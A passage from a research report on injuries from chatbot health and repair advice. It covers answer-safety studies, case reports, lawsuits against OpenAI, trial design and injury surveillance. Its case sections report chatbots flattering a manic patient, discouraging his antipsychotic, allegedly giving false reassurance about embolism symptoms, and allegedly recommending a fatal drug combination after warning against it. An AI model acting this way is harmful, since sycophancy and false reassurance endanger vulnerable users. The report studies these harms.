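*Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* likewise found no harmful recommendations in the models' answers about rectal prolapse, but some answers left out clinically important information. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. The Draelos study used older models, including GPT-4o, and covered a wider range of questions, so the difference could be due to improved models, easier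 questions about rectal prolapse, or both.

Chatbots can also compare well with trained people. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about the urgency of 76.1% of children's cases, while nurses agreed with them on 53.1% and Grok 3 on only 47.0%. A parent who used ChatGPT 4o might therefore get a better assessment than from a nurse, but only if the parent supplied the same information as in the study. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives reason to doubt that parents would.

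### Does sounding sure change what people do?

Neither people's ability to recognize bad advice nor a chatbot's warnings that it is unsure seems to be reliable protection. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot. Five contained advice that the researchers considered wrong. On average, 23% of participants thought the wrong advice was accurate. The figure was 11% for a false claim about heartburn but 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision, where false reassurance could be much more dangerous.

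People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its answer included words like "probably". But in several cases they were much less willing to follow its advice than its apparent confidence would suggest.

The effect of disclaimers was just as unclear. Between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after reading advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% without one. But Denecke and Gabarron didn't show the same advice with and without a disclaimer, so the type of illness could account for any difference. They also asked people what they would do, not what they had done. The results cast doubt on whether a standard disclaimer makes bad advice safe, but they don't show that disclaimers are useless. A warning tied to the symptom, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance now, may work better than a general statement that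 a chatbot isn't a doctor.

A chatbot's stated confidence may not help users tell dangerous answers from good ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

Models also differ greatly in how often they admit to not knowing something, according to published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that measures how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly.

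These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. As an invented example, suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the rest. The first gives a wrong answer to 12% of all questions and the second to 5%, but the second also declines to answer 45%. Whether the second model is safer depends on what people do when it declines, as with a refusal. The test also covers general factual questions, so it doesn't show how often these models guess about doses or wiring.

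### From bad answers to injuries

None of these studies measured how many people were hurt, and the quality of answers isn't enough to estimate that number, because injuries also depend on whether people act on the advice and what happens when they do. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot a question, 5% get an unsafe answer, 60% of those follow it, and 10% of those are injured, for a total of 300 injuries. If the same people had searched the web instead, suppose 10% would have found unsafe advice, but only 20% of those would have trusted it enough to follow it. With the same risk for those who act, 200 would be injured. In this hypothetical example, the chatbot gives half as much unsafe advice but causes more injuries because people trust it more. Meghan Drummond of the UVA poison center thinks people do trust chatbots more than articles, but the size of that difference is unknown.

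The trial by Bean and colleagues comes closest to a real comparison, because it recorded what people decided to do after using each source. They chose the right level of care about equally often with either one. If that result held for people who were really ill, replacing a search engine with a chatbot in 2024 would have made little difference to how many chose correctly. It could still have changed the number of injuries, since the wrong choices might have been more dangerous with one source than with the other.

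A search engine may also be the wrong baseline for many users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Without a chatbot, some of them would have made an appointment, and others would have ignored the problem. A chatbot no safer than a search engine could harm the first group and help the second.

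*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed research on false health information from AI, both deliberate deception and models' own mistakes, and found very little evidence connecting it to lasting changes in behavior or to clinical harm. This gap in the evidence does not show that the harm is rare. For household repairs and other physical tasks, even the comparison that Bean and colleagues made is missing, because the hazard benchmarks tested models without users.

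## What case reports of AI-guided self-treatment show

Studies of chatbot advice usually end before anyone acts on it. In case reports, doctors describe an individual patient's illness and trace it back to its cause. These reports can show that a chatbot probably contributed to a real injury, but not how often this happens. Doctors have published few case reports involving chatbots so far, and the best known is about a man who tried to give up salt.

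### Three months without chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no known history of mental illness, and at first he said he took no medicines or supplements.

He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

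Bromide is chemically similar to chloride, but it is poisonous if enough builds up in the body. It was a common ingredient of sedatives in the early 20th century, when bromide poisoning may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. US regulators eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989, so few doctors today expect to see a case.

The first clue came from the man's blood tests. His chloride seemed far too high, at 126 against a normal maximum of 108. Doctors use this figure to calculate the anion gap, a check on whether the main charged particles in the blood balance:

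anion gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) = 141 − (126 + 36) = −21

Positive and negative charges in the blood must be equal, but the anion gap formula leaves out more negative particles than positive ones, so a normal result is a small positive number. A result of −21 suggests that one of the readings is wrong. Here, the chloride test was also picking up bromide. If it had counted each bromide particle as one chloride particle, the gap would have looked normal, because the bromide had taken the chloride's place. But most tests react more strongly to bromide than to chloride (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023, *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*), so the reading came out much too high.

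With help from poison control specialists, the doctors ruled out other causes of a false reading. A bromide test eventually found a level about 230 times the upper limit of normal.

The man was hallucinating within a day of his admission. He tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him fluids and an antipsychotic. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital and was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks after leaving. He could tell the doctors about his experiment only once he had begun to improve.

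### The missing conversation

The doctors never saw what ChatGPT had told him. From the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect the swap he read about was meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This result makes his account more believable but can't establish what he read, because a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and the conversation before it.

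Without the conversation, it is also hard to say what kind of mistake ChatGPT made. It may have wrongly recommended eating bromide, or it may have correctly described a use in cleaning that the man then applied to his diet, in which case its main fault was not including a warning. Later accounts often leave out this uncertainty. For example, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

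Newer models seem less likely to repeat the mistake, since none of the four chatbots that Illingworth informally tested in October 2026 did so.

The case is close to a real-life example of partial uplift. The man's own reading had not given him a way to carry out his plan, and ChatGPT appears to have supplied the next step. Without it, he might have dropped the idea. But he was unusually determined: he distilled his own water and kept to a diet so restrictive that he was short of several vitamins. In Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), the psychiatrist Packer wonders whether he already had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy fixation on pure food. Without ChatGPT, the man might have kept looking until he found another substitute, perhaps a harmless one.

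Packer also describes people who got bromide poisoning without AI guidance. One of her patients, an older man with diabetes, was drinking six or seven bottles a day of a stomach remedy that then contained bromide. He became convinced that aliens were invading and assaulted a junior doctor. His doctors couldn't explain his condition until his wife showed them a bottle of the remedy she had in her purse.

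### Scoring the evidence

A case like this needs evidence both that bromide made the man ill and that ChatGPT led him to take it. For the first claim, drug-safety specialists have a standard tool, the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues introduced in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). It consists of ten questions about a suspected drug reaction. The link is rated definite if the total score is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less.

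Eichenberger and colleagues did not publish a score, but their report contains enough detail to work one out.

| Naranjo question | Bromide case | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish that the substance can do this? | Yes | 1 |
| Did the illness begin after the person took it? | Yes | 2 |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | Yes | 1 |
| Could something else have caused the illness? | Probably not | 2 |
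| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | Yes | 1 |
| Does other objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Yes | 1 |
| Four other questions, such as whether it returned on a second exposure | Unknown or not tried | 0 |
| Total | Probable | 8 |

The fourth answer is open to dispute, because the man was short of vitamin B12, and a lack of it can also cause psychiatric symptoms. Changing that answer to yes would replace the 2 points with −1 and lower the total to 5, which still counts as probable. The surest way to reach "definite" would be to give him bromide again and see whether he fell ill, but no doctor would do that.

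The scale can't be used for the second claim because no blood test can show whether a chatbot influenced someone. Eichenberger and colleagues repeated the exposure in a sense by putting their own question to ChatGPT, but this could show only whether the model would give the answer again, not whether the man would have acted without it.

Four simpler questions are more useful for comparing cases:

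1. Is the conversation preserved?
2. Did the advice come before the act?
3. Is the medical cause confirmed?
4. Would the person probably have acted anyway?

The fourth question is about the baseline and is usually the hardest to answer. A saved conversation helps because it may show whether the person had already decided what to do.

### What a transcript adds

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a chat transcript, which the doctors in the bromide case lacked. The patient, a British man in his thirties, provided his conversation with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time. The conversation began after he had taken several recreational drugs at an event and continued until he was in an emergency department about a week later. By then he had slept about five hours in six nights and believed his brain had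 been rewired and perfected. Doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychosis, brought on by the drugs.

ChatGPT is more likely to have affected his treatment than his decision to take the drugs. The conversation began after he took them, so it can't have led him to do so, although he may have had earlier conversations that Shah and Morrin did not see. Doctors in the emergency department prescribed an antipsychotic, but ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements. He refused the antipsychotic and told the staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

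The transcript also includes details that the man might not have remembered. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT answered, "You're not broken. You're expanding". When he asked why he was in the hospital, it told him that without the full context of his "inner awakening", his behavior could look like mania. He doesn't appear to have asked for this flattery in that conversation. ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. Quoting only a few lines could make the chatbot look much better or much worse than it was.

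Even with a transcript, nobody can be sure what he would have done without the chatbot. He agreed to take the antipsychotic once he was on a psychiatric ward, where his care plan didn't allow ChatGPT, which suggests that the chatbot had influenced his refusal. But during a later stay in a private hospital he stopped taking it against medical advice, even though he had agreed to keep restricting his chatbot use, so he may have had his own reasons for refusing it. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

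After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to another model, possibly one from a different company, and it suggested speaking to a doctor. This comparison was informal too, but it fits Shah and Morrin's warning that one version of one chatbot is a poor guide to others.

### HIV medicine without a doctor

In January 2026 a 45-year-old man was in critical condition in a New Delhi hospital with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare drug reaction in which the skin and the lining of the mouth and eyes blister and peel. His doctors said a chatbot had advised him to take medicines that prevent HIV after a possible exposure, according to NDTV. He had bought a 28-day course without a prescription.

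NDTV doesn't name the chatbot or quote the conversation, and its timeline is confusing. It reports that the man took the full course but also that the reaction began within a week. If both are true, he may have kept taking the drugs after he became ill, which would make the lack of a warning about when to stop especially important. Much of the article covers a different treatment, which people take before exposure to HIV.

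It is also unclear how much the chatbot added to the risk. A doctor might have prescribed the same drugs, and this reaction can follow a correct prescription. But a doctor would first have checked whether he needed them, and should have told him which symptoms meant he must stop taking them. The person who sold him the drugs without a prescription removed another safeguard.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

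A chatbot can also cause harm by leading someone to delay seeing a doctor. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes an early example. A man who developed vision problems after a heart procedure relied on ChatGPT's explanation of them and put off getting help. He turned out to have had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that often warns of a stroke.

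Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in July 2026. He had been having dizzy spells, and he claims that in 2025 GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in the hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News. He also claims that ChatGPT at first told him to consult a professional but later stopped, the kind of change that poison specialists have warned about.

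The suit appears to blame ChatGPT for both causing the embolism and delaying its treatment. FindLaw reports that one of Winters's doctors allegedly attributed the clot to his lack of movement. But Winters says he had "serious symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks" that ChatGPT attributed to something else, according to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law. Both accounts could be true if the first clots were small and rest made them worse. But if he already had clots when he first asked about his symptoms, the delay would matter more than the advice to rest. Medical records could help establish when the clots formed.

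Winters had discussed his diagnoses and test results with ChatGPT for months, so he was evidently willing to see doctors. This makes it more plausible that he would have gone back sooner without the chatbot's reassurance. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

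The other suit concerns Sam Nelson, a California college student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, aged 19. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* cites an SFGATE report that a toxicology test found a fatal combination of alcohol and other drugs.

According to PPC Land (2026), the family's complaint includes screenshots of his conversations from April 2023 to the morning he died. In April 2024, ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about recreational drugs. His parents allege that this changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o the following month. They also allege that on his last day, ChatGPT warned him that a type of drug combination could stop a person's breathing, then recommended such a combination to relieve his nausea. As his symptoms got worse, it allegedly made more suggestions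 without telling him to get medical help.

If the screenshots are accurate and complete, ChatGPT gave a warning and then contradicted it. That may have been more dangerous than giving no warning, because Nelson could reasonably have taken the later answer as an exception for his situation. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, Nelson had once assured his mother that ChatGPT must be correct because it could draw on the whole internet.

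The teenager would probably have used drugs without ChatGPT. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* reports that he appeared to use them partly to treat his own anxiety and depression. According to PPC Land's timeline, ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user, recorded in June 2024 that he had a problem with several drugs. That was three weeks after the release of GPT-4o, so the problem almost certainly began earlier. It is much less clear whether he would have taken the same combination on his last day without ChatGPT. He often asked whether something was safe, which suggests that a firm no, or an instruction to call an ambulance, might have changed what he did.

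In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, OpenAI calls the death heartbreaking and says the version of ChatGPT the son used is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Both lawsuits ask the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs urgent medical care, and Nelson's parents also want it to refuse all questions about illicit drugs. Ending the conversation would prevent further bad advice, but it would help the user only if ChatGPT first told them to call an ambulance. A refusal might also have left Nelson to guess, which is the main objection supporters of harm reduction would raise.

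### How the cases compare

The table applies the four questions to each case. In the British patient's case, the act is his refusal of the antipsychotic. In the two lawsuits, the answers about the advice rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Conversation preserved? | Advice came first? | Medical cause confirmed? | Would have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | No | Yes, by his account | Yes, by a blood test | Perhaps, but probably not with bromide |
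| British psychosis | Yes, one conversation | Probably | Drugs are the likely cause of the episode | Possibly, since he later refused it again |
| Delhi HIV medicine | None published | Yes, according to his doctors | Doctors blame the medicines | Unknown |
| Winters | At least in part | Allegedly | Embolism yes, its cause less clear | Perhaps not, since he had seen doctors |
| Nelson | Yes, over two years | Allegedly | Yes, by a toxicology test | Drug use yes, the final combination unclear |

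In all five cases, the last question has no firm yes or no answer for the act that did the harm. The bromide case has the strongest medical evidence but no record of the conversation. The Nelson case has both a toxicology result and a long record of conversations, but the public has seen mainly excerpts chosen by his parents' lawyers, and OpenAI may dispute the lawyers' interpretation. A full record that both sides could examine would be much better evidence than either side's excerpts.

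The cases are also weak evidence about current models. Three of the five involve GPT-4o in or around 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to that model in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, and several of the complaints in these cases fit that description. Newer models may not have this problem, but they may have new ones that doctors haven't noticed yet.

### Few reports, then and now

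Doctors had similar worries about the early internet. In *Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information on the Internet* (2002), Crocco, Villasis-Keever and Jadad searched the medical literature for cases of harm from online health information. They went through 1,512 abstracts, read 186 papers in full, and found only three that met their criteria. One described two cases of emotional distress after poor searches, another described a cancer patient whose liver and kidneys failed after he followed misinformation about a medicine, and the third described dogs that had been poisoned.

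Crocco and colleagues thought the risk might be low, doctors might not be reporting cases, or bias might have affected what was published. Their total also depended on what they counted. *Poison on Line* (1997), by Weisbord, Soule and Kimmel, describes a man whose kidneys failed after he read about a liqueur on a website and drank a plant extract he had bought online. The reviewers did not include his case among their three, perhaps because they blamed the product more than the information. The man with bromide poisoning also bought his substance online, so a strict reviewer might leave him out too.

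The number of published reports depends on more than the number of injuries:

published reports = injuries × share in which the doctor learns of the chatbot × share of those that someone publishes

A handful of case reports is compatible with either very little harm or a great deal of it, because the number of reports also depends on how often doctors learn about the chatbot and publish the case. To use invented figures, 20 injuries a year would produce five reports if doctors learned about the chatbot in half of them and half of those led to a published report. So would 10,000 injuries a year if doctors learned about the chatbot in 5% of them and published 1% of those.

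Doctors probably miss many cases. Eichenberger and colleagues learned of ChatGPT's role only because their patient recovered enough to explain it. If he had died, they might have found the bromide and never known why he took it. Journals also prefer unusual cases, so they are less likely to publish a report about someone who waited a day too long to see a doctor or took an ordinary painkiller for too long, even if thousands of others have done the same.

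Because so many people use chatbots, it is even more likely that some harm goes unreported. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of them may have been ill regardless of the chatbot, and an automated analysis could misjudge many conversations. But Shah and Morrin mention only two earlier clinical case reports linking a chatbot to psychosis. One is the bromide case. In the other, a medical professional came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT.

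On the other hand, the bromide case made news around the world, and lawyers are bringing cases against OpenAI, so if chatbots were causing strange poisonings every day, we would expect to hear of far more than a few. The small number of reports is therefore some evidence against severe, obvious injuries being very common, but it is weak evidence about delayed care and other harms that look like ordinary illness.

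The early internet is also a reason for caution, because an accurate low count in a technology's first years can still be a poor forecast. The 2002 review came out before YouTube existed, and by 2021 woodturners had counted 30 deaths from a hobby that spread largely through online videos.

Shah and Morrin, like the doctors in the bromide case, want clinicians to ask patients where they get their health information, including whether they use chatbots. If many clinicians start asking, the number of published cases will probably rise even if the number of injuries does not.

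## How studies and injury records could count dangerous failures

Case reports can't show how often AI guidance injures people, because doctors publish so few of them and nobody knows how many people followed similar advice unharmed. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study the harms of new treatments. They usually deal with it by recording what happens to everyone in a trial, whether or not the treatment works.

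### What clinical trials already record

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a widely used checklist for publishing randomized trials in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the current version's 30 items, several of which deal with harm. Under these, researchers should explain how they defined and assessed harms, how they compared them statistically, and what rules they had for stopping the trial early. They should also list all harms or unintended events in each group.

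Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed advice, in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*. They want researchers to say which harms they defined before the trial, because people who choose definitions after seeing the results can hide a harm, for example by merging bleeding with bruising or by reporting only events that affected at least 5% of participants. If nobody came to harm, the researchers should report zero. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against calling a treatment "safe", since the word can suggest that it carries no risk.

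Researchers can collect reports of harm systematically, by asking every participant the same questions, or wait for participants to mention harms themselves. An uplift trial could do both. A short questionnaire after each session would pick up burns and cuts that people consider too minor to mention, and an open question might reveal harms that the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

A trial can also miss harm if it stops checking too soon. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that checked for a reaction to the blood thinner heparin during the first five days after surgery, although the reaction takes five to 14 days to develop. Trials of AI guidance could miss delayed harm in the same way. The man with bromide poisoning had followed his diet for three months, and a badly repaired extension cord might not shock anyone until long after a trial had ended.

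Some trials have an independent safety board that decides whether the treatment caused a particular harm. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) defines an adverse event as anything bad that happens to a participant, and an adverse reaction as an adverse event that researchers attribute to the treatment. In an uplift trial, any burn would be an adverse event, and a board could read the participant's conversation with the AI to decide whether bad advice had caused it.

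But a randomized trial doesn't depend entirely on such judgments. If burns are clearly more common in the group with AI, the AI probably caused the extra ones, even if nobody can tell which those were. Comparing the groups helps with the hardest question about the case reports, whether the person would have acted anyway.

Junqueira and colleagues give the example of the LIFE Study, which tested an exercise program for older people and counted serious injuries from falls. Its researchers expected better balance to prevent falls but recognized that more active people also have more opportunities to fall. A chatbot could likewise make each attempt at a hazardous task safer while encouraging more attempts. A trial should therefore report injuries per person assigned to each group as well as per attempt. The per-person figure includes the effect of participants' extra attempts, and the per-attempt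 figure shows whether attempts became safer.

Reporting guidelines alone don't ensure that studies report harms well. Junqueira and colleagues looked at reviews covering 522 medical trials and found that compliance with the items in an earlier harms checklist ranged from 9% to 69%. They also cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

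### What uplift guidance asks for

Published guidance on uplift studies covers harm to participants unevenly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closest to medical practice, with a guideline on reporting important harms, unintended effects and adverse events. It tells researchers to choose categories of harm in advance, such as loss of skill and over-reliance on AI.

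Vaccaro and colleagues don't include injury to participants among the outcomes they recommend measuring. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider observers essential for safety, and those observers could also record accidents and near accidents with little extra work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state clearly what an uplift experiment is large enough to detect. It also warns that one participant might contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples. Similarly, one person's mistake could injure several people nearby. Researchers would then have to record who caused each accident as well as who was hurt. A statistical test that treated the injuries as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

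Hong and colleagues write that their 153-person trial satisfies the CONSORT 2025 requirements, but their paper gives no count of injuries or adverse events in either group. Reporting the count, even if it was zero, would have set a useful precedent for later trials.

### How many people would a trial need?

Even a carefully recorded zero can be weak evidence. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that none of the 77 people in that trial's AI group suffered an injury. If each person's true risk were p, the chance of seeing no injuries among n people would be:

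(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians often take the upper limit to be the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since higher values would make it even smaller. For small risks, the limit is about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 77 people, the limit is 3 ÷ 77, or about 3.9%. Even a task that injured one person in 30 would have about a 7% chance of leaving all 77 unharmed. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 people with no injuries.

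Comparing two groups takes more people. A common formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size p₁ − p₂. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group.

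| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 3.8% | 1.9% | About 1,200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The second row uses the injury rates from the invented household example near the beginning, in which safer advice halved the chance of injury in each attempt. A study would need about 2,400 people in total to confirm even that large an improvement.

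Stricter standards would raise these numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 3,800 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would take about 3,900 per group at 80% power. But it allows a looser level for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so a trial this large might qualify for the usual 5%.

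The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial with 2,300 people in each group would cost about $57 million. The real figure would be lower because much of the cost is fixed, but still far more than anyone has spent on a public uplift trial.

If a trial finds no significant rise in injuries, the rates may still differ. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They propose these tests for changes in harmful ability, but the tests would work equally well for injuries. Researchers would first have to decide how large an increase they could tolerate, such as one extra injury per 1,000 people.

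### Measuring danger without putting people at risk

The main obstacle is ethical, not financial. Medical trials can accept some risk because the treatment might help the participants or other patients. A volunteer who does a dangerous repair for an hourly wage gets no comparable benefit, and no ethics board should approve a trial that can produce a result only if people get hurt. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should use safe substitutes for harmful tasks. Other fields have several ways to study danger indirectly.

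Aviation safety relies heavily on reports of near misses, events that could have caused an accident but didn't. Since the 1970s, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report them. In an uplift trial, a near miss might be an observer having to step in, or a participant skipping a check that the real task would require. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a trial that counts them can be much smaller. If they affected 10% of people without AI and 20% with it, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

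AI might change how often a near miss turns into an injury. A chatbot could lead twice as many people into a dangerous situation but also persuade half of them to stop in time, which would leave the number of injuries unchanged. A trial should therefore record whether the participant noticed the danger, and whether the AI's advice or the observer prevented the accident.

Simulated tasks let people make mistakes that would otherwise hurt them. Pilots practice emergencies in flight simulators, and medical students practice on mannequins. For home repairs, researchers could build a mock-up that carries no dangerous current but records when someone touches a part that would normally be live. Participants would probably take more chances than at home because they would know they couldn't get hurt. This would make the injury rate look too high, but comparing people with and without AI could still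 be useful if AI didn't change how much extra risk they took.

Researchers also need to know whether a safe task predicts behavior in a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on 18 characteristics and choosing a substitute with similar scores. In their worked example, which uses hypothetical scores, a harmless biology task stands in for a dangerous one. The two tasks differ by no more than 0.2 on any of the 14 characteristics that describe the thinking, knowledge and resources involved. They differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that describe risk, such as whether the damage is reversible, but the method still rates the harmless task as a promising substitute. That rating may be reasonable for predicting who would finish the dangerous task, but it gives little assurance that the substitute would predict injuries.

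Experts can also judge danger from what participants write or do. To prevent bias, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using graders who have no other role in the study and don't know which group produced each piece of work. It also suggests checking how closely the graders agree, with a minimum score of 0.70 on a common measure of agreement. Graders who look for errors that would make a weapons plan fail could also judge whether each error might injure someone, and who that would be.

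Blinding would be harder for hazard ratings than for laboratory samples, because text copied from a chatbot is often easy to recognize. To address this, researchers could show graders a plain list of what each participant did or intended to do next. The ratings would still be predictions, so researchers should check them against real injuries where records exist.

### Asking injured people where they got the idea

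Studying injuries that hospitals and poison centers have already recorded puts nobody at additional risk. Researchers could start by searching the short accident descriptions in NEISS, the US injury surveillance system, for the names of chatbots. Someone would have to read every match, because "Claude" and "Gemini" have other meanings and some patients will have consulted a chatbot only after the accident. For example, a record saying that ChatGPT told someone to go to the emergency room may describe good advice.

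The search would probably find few cases. Suppose chatbot advice contributed to one in 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 injuries NEISS records each year, or 400 injuries. If 10% of those patients mentioned the advice and staff wrote it down half the time, a search that missed nothing would find 20 cases. CPSC, which runs NEISS, requires at least that many before it considers a national estimate stable. The planned replacement for NEISS, with about 2 million records a year, would yield about 100 cases on the same assumptions.

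A dedicated field for the source of instructions would be much better. Staff could choose from options such as a friend, a manual, a video, a chatbot or none, and record whether the patient consulted the source before or after the injury. The form would also need a "not asked" option, or a hospital too busy to ask would appear to have no chatbot injuries. Poison centers may be the easiest place to begin, since their specialists already ask callers what happened. The head of the Paris poison center could already roughly estimate the share of callers who had consulted Google or a chatbot.

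The field would still cover only people who were hurt. A case-control study, which compares injured people with similar uninjured people, could partly make up for this. Suppose 60 of 200 people injured during a certain repair had used a chatbot, compared with 40 of 200 who did the same repair safely. The odds of chatbot use would be 60 to 140 in the injured group and 40 to 160 in the uninjured group, so the odds ratio would be about 1.7.

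This result would not prove that chatbots caused the extra injuries, because inexperienced people may be more likely both to ask for help and to have accidents. Injured people may also remember the advice better or be more inclined to blame it. The comparison would include only people who attempted the repair, so it could not show how many did so only because a chatbot made the job look manageable. Interviewers could ask them, but the answers would be partly guesswork.

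### What incident databases and reporting laws miss

Public databases of AI failures collect individual stories, so they are useful for spotting new kinds of harm but poor for counting injuries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1281* describes two patients in Hyderabad, India. A kidney transplant recipient reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicines on a chatbot's suggestion and lost the transplant. A man with diabetes allegedly developed a dangerously low sodium level after a chatbot advised him to cut out salt.

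The entry is based on two published reports and describes the harms as alleged. The coverage also mentioned a third case, which the editors recognized as the bromide poisoning they had already listed. Otherwise, the database might have included the same man twice.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give the number of people hurt. Incident 1281 covers two patients under one number. The database also groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier incident under that incident, as "variants". Twenty similar poisonings could therefore appear as one incident with 19 variants. A variant doesn't need to have been reported elsewhere first, which implies that an ordinary incident does, so an injury that no journalist or doctor writes about is likely to be missing from the main list.

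Legal reporting duties don't fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The definition includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes any death or injury that results from a stolen model or from a developer losing control of one. Developers don't have to report a single injury that happened because a user followed bad advice about a repair or a home remedy.

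A failed attack could also fall outside the law. If a chatbot helped someone with a chemical plot that went wrong and injured 30 neighbors, there would be too few casualties to meet the catastrophic threshold. The law also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This exclusion resembles the baseline in an uplift study, but it depends only on whether the information is public, not on whether the person would have found or acted on it.

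New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report. The version legislators first passed set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so it too appears to leave out a single user hurt by following a chatbot's advice. Both laws address catastrophes, and including every injury might make the most urgent reports harder to notice. A separate system for smaller harms, with longer deadlines, would avoid that problem.

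### Counting attempts from developers' logs

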